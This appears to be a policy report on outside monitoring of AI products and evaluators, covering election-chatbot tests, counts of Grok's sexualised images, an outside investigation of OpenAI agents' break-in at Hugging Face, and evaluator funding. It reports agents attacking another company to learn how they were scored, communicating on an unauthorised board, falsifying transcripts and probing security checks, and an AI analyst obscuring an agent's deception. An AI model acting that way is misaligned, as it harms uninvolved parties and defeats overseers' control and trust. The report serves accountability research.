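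AliExpress made binding commitments on public data in June 2025, and in October that year the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. The case against X took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a decision. The Commission is also responsible for making platforms comply with vetted requests, so a platform that defied one could delay a study for a long time even if it eventually paid a fine. For public data, the Commission looks for signs that a company is breaking the rules systematically and doesn't rule on individual complaints, so a researcher refused by a platform can contribute to a case against it and still not get the data in time to use it.

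## How outside groups monitor AI products without the company's help

Researchers can still study what a platform's AI products do in public after the platform has refused them access. Monitoring groups question chatbots as customers would, copy what the products post, and gather material from users. They can work quickly. In January 2026, AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, published an analysis of 20,000 AI-generated images three days after collecting them. But these groups have little legal protection.

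### The main methods

The simplest method is to ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check the answers. Because the outside group chooses the questions, it can compare companies and see whether a product improves. Checking takes far longer than asking. If a group asked seven chatbots 20 questions about each US state, it would have 7,000 answers to check. At three minutes each, this would take one person 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks, and they would have to start again after a major update.

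Test prompts can't show how often real users ask such questions, but the company can count them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, which outsiders have no way to repeat. About 0.51% of US conversations in the consumer app for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% people asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, which in a sample of 250,000 would be five conversations.

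Test prompts also don't measure how the answers affect people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. A chatbot with a high error rate may therefore not leave its users worse informed overall, although one wrong deadline can still keep someone from voting.

Test accounts let a researcher see a product as a particular kind of user does, such as a 13-year-old. This matters because models answer differently depending on who the user appears to be, as Transluce found. An account can also test how a company handles complaints. In Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, the head of technology research at AlgorithmWatch describes reporting a post that advertised a tool for undressing people in photos. X replied that the post did not violate its policies. That reply shows that X got one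 complaint wrong, but a group would need to file many more to estimate how often this happens. Someone also has to set up each account, make it believable and replace it if the company closes it.

Collecting public outputs is the best way to find out what a product has done for real users, and on what scale. It misses private use, which makes up nearly all use of most chatbots. Collection can be quick, but sorting by hand is slow. At ten seconds per image, one person would need 56 hours to sort 20,000 images and almost seven working years to sort 4.4 million. Monitors therefore use AI models to sort the material, and check some of the results by hand.

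Users can donate data from private conversations or personalised feeds, for example through a browser extension. New York University researchers collected advertisements this way, and Facebook told them to stop. Volunteers are rarely typical users, though, and people who use a product to harm others have no reason to donate the evidence. The outside group also has to recruit volunteers, keep the software working and remove personal details.

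Incident reports require the least effort from each contributor. They can reveal a kind of harm that no tester had thought to look for, but not how common it is, because nobody reports the uses that went well. But the people who run an incident database must keep merging duplicates and checking claims for as long as it operates.

### Seven chatbots on voting

In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the practical details of voting in the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR reported the results in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*.

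Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which takes prompts from programs rather than people, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. Monitors prefer such interfaces because these let them send thousands of questions automatically, but voters mostly use the website or the app. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website.

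That reply answers most of the objection, provided the web check included enough questions to Claude. With only 50 answers, a true error rate of one in three could easily be measured as anywhere from 20% to 46%. Microsoft did not dispute the method and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Other groups tested chatbots on elections that year and got very different failure rates, largely because they counted different things. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, classed 29% of answers to generic English questions as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and 12% as capable of misleading voters. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in six states and found that fewer than half directed voters to the state's official election website.

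The highest figure comes from Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. A factually correct answer could fail because it cited a poor source.

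The four groups did some of the same work, but nobody can compare their results to see whether chatbots improved between May and October. Separate tests do prevent a mistake in one group's questions from affecting the other groups' results. But if the groups had shared even a small set of questions and scoring rules, they could have measured change over time with little extra work.

### Counting Grok's images

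Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, where users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025, users began asking it in huge numbers to undress women and children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could measure the abuse.

One named researcher, Bouchaud, produced the AI Forensics count. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Bouchaud gathered 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images it had generated since Christmas, collecting them on 2 January 2026. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person seemed and whether they wore minimal clothing, then checked 100 images by hand and went through those that appeared to show minors. Thirty showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, and Grok had also depicted some children under five. Only 6% of all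 the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users. AI Forensics had put the findings online by 5 January, the date on its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

On 22 January, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, each published a larger estimate. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes both methods.

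| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | Just over 3 million in 11 days |

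The three shares don't show a trend, because the definitions differ. CCDH included people in swimwear, for instance, and the Times counted only women. But in all three counts, a large part of what Grok produced was sexual. The Times also found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. That was about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

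The best-known number from the episode is CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. CCDH found 101 such images in its sample and scaled up to Grok's total output. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Later accounts have left out this uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This wording turns an estimate into a minimum and may put some images in a more serious legal category than CCDH did.

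Incident databases can introduce errors. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that gives a total of about 3 million "non-consensual" images, although consent was not among the criteria that Conger and colleagues report for CCDH's count. Many of the people shown had clearly not consented, but nobody had counted how many.

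Another widely used figure circulated in two versions. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) reports about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a 24-hour period, while Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports 6,700 for the whole 24 hours. The hourly figure is much more plausible, since the Times estimate works out at more than 8,000 an hour.

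### What regulators did with the counts

Governments had far more legal power than the monitoring groups but relied on outside counts to describe the scale of the problem. California's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* refers to an analysis of 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year, which is almost certainly Bouchaud's. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general demanded further action from xAI, and the Illinois announcement of their letter used the hourly figure. Neither announcement says who did the counting.

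X had already responded in part. On 8 January it limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. Outsiders can't estimate how many such images there are, because the app does not publish them.

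Formal enforcement has been much slower than the counting. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the case remains open. The EU opened its own case two weeks after Ofcom, mainly to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

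Outside evidence on that question is already strong. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in X's three annual risk reports. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents that Vergnolle cites suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Yet the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, eleven months after Bouchaud published. The EU's new ban on AI tools that create fake nude images took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that another rule will help much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

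### What a surge does to a small group

Sampling helps a small group handle much of a sudden rise in volume. A random sample of 20,000 images is enough to estimate a 65% share to within about one percentage point, whether the total is 300,000 images or 4 million. Bouchaud could therefore finish in days an analysis that would have taken years if someone had to look at every image.

Other parts of the work do grow. X tightened its rules twice in about a week, and each change required a new count to find out whether it had worked. Someone also had to look at the images of children, a task no group should leave entirely to software. Several groups measured the same stream of posts at the same time. The detection company Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, and another researcher catalogued almost 500 cases. The app and the website, which were harder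 to study, got less attention.

Bouchaud does not say how many hours the work took or whether AI Forensics put aside other projects for it, so the effect on the group's other monitoring is unknown. But at a group where one person does both the research and the writing, a second urgent case in the same week would probably have had to wait.

In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for public data to help build a system that detects "nudify" tools on large platforms. X refused, and AlgorithmWatch still had no access when the Grok scandal broke half a year later.

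### Pressure on monitors

X rejected AlgorithmWatch's application for data, saying the group had failed to connect its research to the systemic risks listed in the EU's Digital Services Act. Marsh notes that X has rejected many other applications in exactly the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained in July 2025 and later emailed X's staff but got no answer. The Commission fined X in December 2025, partly over researchers' access to data, and in July 2026 approved the company's plan to correct its violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Apple's and Google's app stores gave AlgorithmWatch data fairly easily, while Meta's official tool came with conditions that made it harder to report harmful content.

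A group without official access can scrape public posts, but since September 2023 X's terms of service have forbidden this unless X agrees in writing. The European Commission has rejected such bans, but only for research on risks in the EU, so its position doesn't help a group that studies American users. Chatbot companies often forbid customers to get around a model's safeguards, which is what safety testers try to do.

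Groups that break such terms can be sued. X sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data for research that showed a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the company. A judge dismissed the case, but X appealed, and Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the appeal was still pending. A small group can win in the first court and still be paying lawyers more than two years after being sued.

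CCDH has also come under pressure from the US government. On 23 December 2025, days before the Grok surge, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pushing American platforms to censor speech. One was CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, who lives in the United States. Two days later a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining Ahmed, who was still leading CCDH when it published its Grok estimate. In December 2026 Vergnolle described intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators, who act on monitors' findings, to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

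Public money has become less dependable too. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation, among other subjects. That June a federal judge ordered it to restore grants, but only to researchers at the University of California. The cuts would not have directly affected AI Forensics, because its core funding comes from three private foundations. But a university team wanting to take over some of its work might now struggle to pay for it.

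### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers for testing a product if they follow certain rules. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Many speakers at the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI wanted both. They pointed to software security, where companies commonly publish rules for reporting flaws and some pay people who find them. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs such programmes, said they had reduced the legal risk for people who test AI models.

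AI has no settled rules for what testers should do after finding a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it was unclear whom to warn when a flaw in one company's model also affects every business that builds on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme in which developers would describe more fully what a model is supposed to do, and an adjudication process would settle disputes over whether a reported problem is a flaw. Without such a process, a company could accept researchers' right to test its model and still dismiss every flaw they report.

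Companies have good reason to be cautious. They often can't tell a tester from a criminal, and criminals can copy a published method for defeating a safeguard. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at the workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects.

Outside monitoring also raises serious privacy concerns. Bouchaud ran face-analysis software on users' profile pictures to estimate their gender, and documented sexualised images of minors without sharing them publicly. A careless group could do real damage with such material. But companies can also use privacy as an excuse. When Facebook disabled the New York University researchers' accounts in August 2021, it cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

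Conditions could address most of these concerns. Researchers could be required to report dangerous flaws to the company before publishing, collect no more personal data than they need and store it securely. It is harder to settle who decides whether a researcher qualifies. If an independent body had to approve everyone in advance, companies would have more reason to trust the testers, but the body could develop a backlog like that of the EU's data coordinators. Even a month's wait would have been too long when Grok's output rose 14-fold in nine days. A rule that protects anyone who meets the conditions, and settles disputes afterwards, would suit monitoring groups better, although a small group would then bear the risk of wrongly concluding that it had met them.

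Voluntary promises would also leave out the companies where researchers most need protection. X sued CCDH, so it seems unlikely to offer one, and a law would have to protect researchers who study X. A company's promise also can't override criminal law, and in many countries a researcher who got a chatbot to produce sexual images of children could be committing a crime.

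## What happened when serious incidents needed outside investigators

Grok's images were public, but when AI agents misbehave inside a developer's own systems, most of the evidence stays there, and investigators can see it only if the company gives them access.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in a coordinated break-in at Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate.

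### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on a narrow investigation.

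Three people did the investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. They arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, planning to stay for two days, but stayed for six (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

OpenAI first gave the three investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and added about 200 when they asked for more. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and the investigators received its full contents late on the last day. They finished a draft over the weekend, warning that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had very little time to study the board and did not know how complete their transcripts were.

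On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for more data, but said they were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. Collecting everything would have taken much longer, so OpenAI invited them back to work on the data they had.

During that visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how much of the relevant activity they were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found three. A sample of 15 is too small for a precise estimate, but OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and put the share found at roughly 30%. After four days on site, the investigators had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

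OpenAI then put together a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the investigators back for the weekend of 15 and 16 August. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimate that they then had transcripts of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

Until the last visit, the investigators had mistaken "PHASEONE", a term they kept seeing, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many of the others. On that visit they also learned that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

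Wijk and colleagues published their report on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. By then they had worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigation took up OpenAI's time as well. The three investigators spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, who were still trying to understand the incident themselves. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct exactly when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate, and more outside staff would not have changed that.

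### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed average of five million tokens each, the whole set would contain 6.5 billion. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 180 working years to read it once.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, roughly what METR pays one technical employee for a year. OpenAI also raised their limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. They eventually searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour. With transcripts of the assumed length, this would take more than 32 hours at the original limit and just over three at the higher one, which mattered because they had two days on site.

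Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. The three humans checked what they could but had to take much of the rest on trust. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

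GPT-5.6 Sol was also a poor choice for analysing the attack, because it had taken part in it. About 5% of the agents ran on it, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model. When it analysed transcripts, it often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and a second AI analyst then suggested that even this account might be too harsh. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, though OpenAI might have been unwilling to send confidential records to a competitor.

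Even so, the investigators say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. Some of their results depend less on the AI's judgement than others. Their count of the messages on the board, for example, is probably about right. Their explanation of why agents joined the attack deserves more caution, because an AI analyst sorted the motives of 100 agents and nobody had time to check its work carefully.

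### What the agreement left out

The investigation had to answer seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test's design had contributed to the incident.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. The investigators also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

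OpenAI also set the period, officially 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from the last seven days. The end date made sense for a study of the attack, since Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. But OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

METR's proposal of 28 July provides a standard for judging what the investigators got.

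| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The main model was unavailable |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Slightly more than 90% of activity on the main message board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
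| Retraining without parts of the data, for an even deeper study | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site within four weeks |

The investigators were probably limited most by not having the model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. Without it, the investigators could not change one condition at a time and see whether the agents still attacked, so they could describe in detail what the agents had done but had few ways to test what had caused it.

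### The dispute over the terms

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that he was troubled by reports that it had restricted the audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He cited the *New York Times*, which had reported that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. He also pointed to nearly 20,000 posts that other researchers had found on an abandoned German website. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. If so, people without special access could find part of the wider story outside the company.

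Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that, as far as they know, the only people who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can work with groups such as METR.

The criticism of the scope is hard to dismiss. People usually investigate an accident to find out why the safeguards failed and how to prevent another, and the agreement ruled out both subjects. The investigators could have refused these terms, which might have pressured OpenAI to improve them. But OpenAI might instead have published only its own account.

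In its defence, OpenAI twice widened access after the investigators pointed out gaps. If it had stopped after the first draft, the public would have received a report based on a minority of the evidence. Before the last visit, it agreed to provide most of what they had asked for. Wijk and colleagues say this greatly strengthened the report, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also acknowledge that they wanted companies to remain willing to invite investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

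This defence addresses the complaint about missing data better than the complaint about scope. By 16 August the investigators had nearly all the transcripts for the week in question, but were still working on the same seven questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

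OpenAI has since used the report to answer questions beyond its scope. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked the company to release its logs. OpenAI's reply referred him to several documents, including the METR and Redwood report, but did not include the logs. Casar's office called the response insufficient in a follow-up letter.

The Senate has also struggled to get information. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained about redactions in OpenAI's report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also said that Sam Altman had declined to testify at a 30 September hearing, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The president of METR, the outside evaluator, did appear and published the statement as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

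A court might uncover more, because it can order a company to hand over evidence. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit."

### Twenty-three incidents and one investigation

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic has described four cybersecurity tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The true number is higher than these 23 incidents, because Anthropic also reported on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

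Assuming that OpenAI's 19 cases include the attack on Hugging Face, that attack appears to be the only one of the 23 cases that outsiders investigated inside the company. Outsiders did discover other incidents. An earlier letter from the Office of Representative Casar mentions two unsanctioned actions by OpenAI-powered agents that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed after its own tests, and another incident identified by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI. But explaining an incident often requires access to the developer's training records or safeguards, which isn't needed to discover one.

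METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May, according to The Decoder. Some of these may be among the 23, so adding the two numbers could count incidents twice.

If all three investigators were present throughout, they spent 18 person-days on site. The full effort was larger, because they also wrote and revised the report between visits. If they worked on it full-time for four weeks, excluding weekends, the total was about 60 person-days. The table also includes a three-month investigation, as a guess at what METR's "weeks or months" might mean. It assumes a working year of 225 days.

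| Effort for each incident | Person-days each | Person-days for 23 incidents | People needed full-time for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site only | 3 × 6 = 18 | 414 | About 2 |
| Four weeks, including the writing | 3 × 20 = 60 | 1,380 | About 6 |
| Three months | 3 × 65 = 195 | 4,485 | About 20 |

The work would have occupied six people for a year, but it would have been concentrated in a much shorter period. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and about 12 weeks later its list had reached 19. A team of three can finish three four-week investigations in 12 weeks, so completing all 23 in that time would have taken eight teams, or 24 people. That is more than two-thirds of METR's staff last summer, and between about a third and three times the estimated full-time supply of frontier evaluators outside government. A single team would have needed 92 weeks,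 and new cases would have kept arriving. At $400,000 each, the credits for 23 investigations would have cost $9.2 million.

Not every incident needs this much work. Many were probably much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, and METR proposes that companies log all incidents but investigate only the most serious ones in depth. If five of the 23 had received a three-month investigation, the total would have been 975 person-days, or a little more than four people working for a year. Outsiders would need some say in choosing the five, because the company could otherwise leave out the most embarrassing cases.

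Investigators might also want to check whether the company had found every incident. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four incidents, and didn't discover one from January until August. Random sampling, which worked well for Grok's images, is almost useless for events this rare. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 20,000 would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including any of them. Investigators would have to repeat the automated scan or closely examine how Anthropic had done it.

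### Signs of overload

Only some of the apparent signs of overload in the Hugging Face investigation clearly resulted from too much work for the people and time available.

| Possible sign | What happened | Was overload the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on automation | AI agents did most of the analysis | Documented: the investigators cite the volume of data and their limited time |
| Unfinished analysis | The investigators had little time to read the results of three of their 12 searches | Documented |
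| Short visits | Two days planned, then two more visits, one of them on a weekend | Inferred: the pressure to publish quickly may explain it |
| Narrow scope | Safeguards, remediation and wider patterns excluded | Inferred, and doubtful: the terms limited what any number of people could examine |
| Less thorough work elsewhere | METR based an October review only on Anthropic's own report | Inferred, and doubtful: METR had agreed to the job before Anthropic offered deeper access |
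| Postponed work elsewhere | No documented case | Inferred only from METR's small size |

The unfinished analysis affected the main questions. One of the neglected searches looked for agents trying to get past automated security checks, which bears directly on whether they hid their actions. The investigators had to study this partly through examples from their second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts. They also discovered one of the agents' experiments too late to learn how it ended, and they could not go back to the records after leaving OpenAI's offices.

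Three more people on site could have read much of this material, even under OpenAI's terms. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI limited the size of the team or METR had no one else to spare. The second explanation is plausible because METR has difficulty hiring. METR may be able to send larger teams in future, since it has raised $71 million and lists incident investigations among the uses of that money in its list of updates.

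There is little evidence that the investigation delayed METR's other projects. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in October it published the results of a test it ran with Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system. The October review of Anthropic's risk report is the project most likely to have been done less thoroughly than usual. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". However, the three reviewers expect different terms for future work, and none of them was among the three Hugging Face investigators.

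That same month, METR also studied in much more depth how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers lacked evidence that METR had already examined, so a larger team would not have helped them.

More investigations will probably be needed. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. Blumenthal's letter cites warnings from safety researchers, including some who worked on the Hugging Face case, that technical changes in GPT-6 Astra could make similar investigations harder. Wijk and colleagues could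 read what the agents had written about their reasons for joining the attack. Without such records, investigators would have to infer the reasons from the agents' actions, which would probably take longer and leave more doubt.

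## Who pays and chooses the evaluators, and how that affects their findings

Evaluators need money and access, and the AI companies they examine can easily supply both. Philanthropists and governments can pay instead, but they bring their own pressures. Who chooses the evaluator may matter even more than who pays, because a company that picks its own evaluator can avoid a strict one without asking anyone to be lenient.

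### Where the money comes from

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluations, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. It also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Anthropic and Accenture do a lot of other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, a consulting practice built around Claude, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It also sells services based on the product its evaluators test, and a damaging finding about Claude could reduce those sales even if Anthropic never complained.

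Accenture's size gives it some protection from pressure by Anthropic. Even if Accenture received all of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest, that would be well under 1% of its revenue, which was about $70 billion in 2025. A small evaluator with one big client would be much easier to pressure. In October Anthropic published criteria for independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably meets these criteria if only its fees are considered, but its consulting practice is harder to judge.

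METR relies on philanthropy and doesn't take funding from frontier developers. Its donors include the Audacious Project, which pools money from several philanthropists. Donors have no product to protect, but they influence which questions get asked. Funders worried about catastrophe will tend to support evaluators who look for signs of it, and may leave the evaluation of hiring software to others. Donors can also stop giving, but this is a distant threat because METR raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

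Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which says it is not a regulator and does not certify AI systems as safe. It has no client to please, but ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also needs developers' cooperation because it tests unreleased models under agreements with them.

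It is unclear whether free access and computing credits should count as payment. METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts credits. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR used roughly $400,000 in credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it could have paid for them itself, since they were worth less than 1% of the money it had just raised. Poorer evaluators often can't do that; the African researchers at Masakhane, for example, needed credits from OpenAI to test its models.

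Access matters more to METR than the credits. No donor could have bought the transcripts of the attack, and OpenAI was free to withhold them.

### How credit ratings failed

In an issuer-pays system, the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. The name comes from credit ratings, which are grades for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge the issuers, meaning the banks and companies that sold the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, ratings of mortgage securities went wrong roughly as follows:

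1. A bank combined thousands of home loans into securities. It wanted the top rating, AAA, because many investors could buy only highly rated debt.
2. The bank showed its plans to several agencies and learned what rating each was likely to give.
3. It hired an agency that would give the rating it wanted, and a stricter agency lost most or all of the fee.
4. Agencies that lost business had a reason to be more generous next time.
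5. Investors saw the final rating but not the less favourable opinions the bank had turned down.
6. When house prices fell, many of the ratings proved wrong at the same time.

Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) by the US government commission that investigated the crisis.

Letting the bank choose the agency is enough to reward leniency, even if no one is bribed and every analyst is honest. Another cause was that the agencies' models underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and agencies paid by investors might have made the same mistake.

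Kalkar and colleagues see the same incentive in AI, where companies usually choose and pay their evaluators. They worry that a voluntary accord between leading AI companies and the White House will entrench that incentive. The signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but a company that chooses its own can choose a lenient one.

For now, the shortage of evaluators may offer some protection against lenient audits. A strict auditor who loses one client can easily find another, and a developer has few other qualified firms to choose from. This would change if dozens of commercial firms entered the market and competed for a handful of developers. Training more auditors without changing who chooses them could therefore make audits more lenient.

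### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that such incentives change what auditors report comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

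Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules. Under these rules, each plant got a randomly chosen auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements (a "back-check"), so an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

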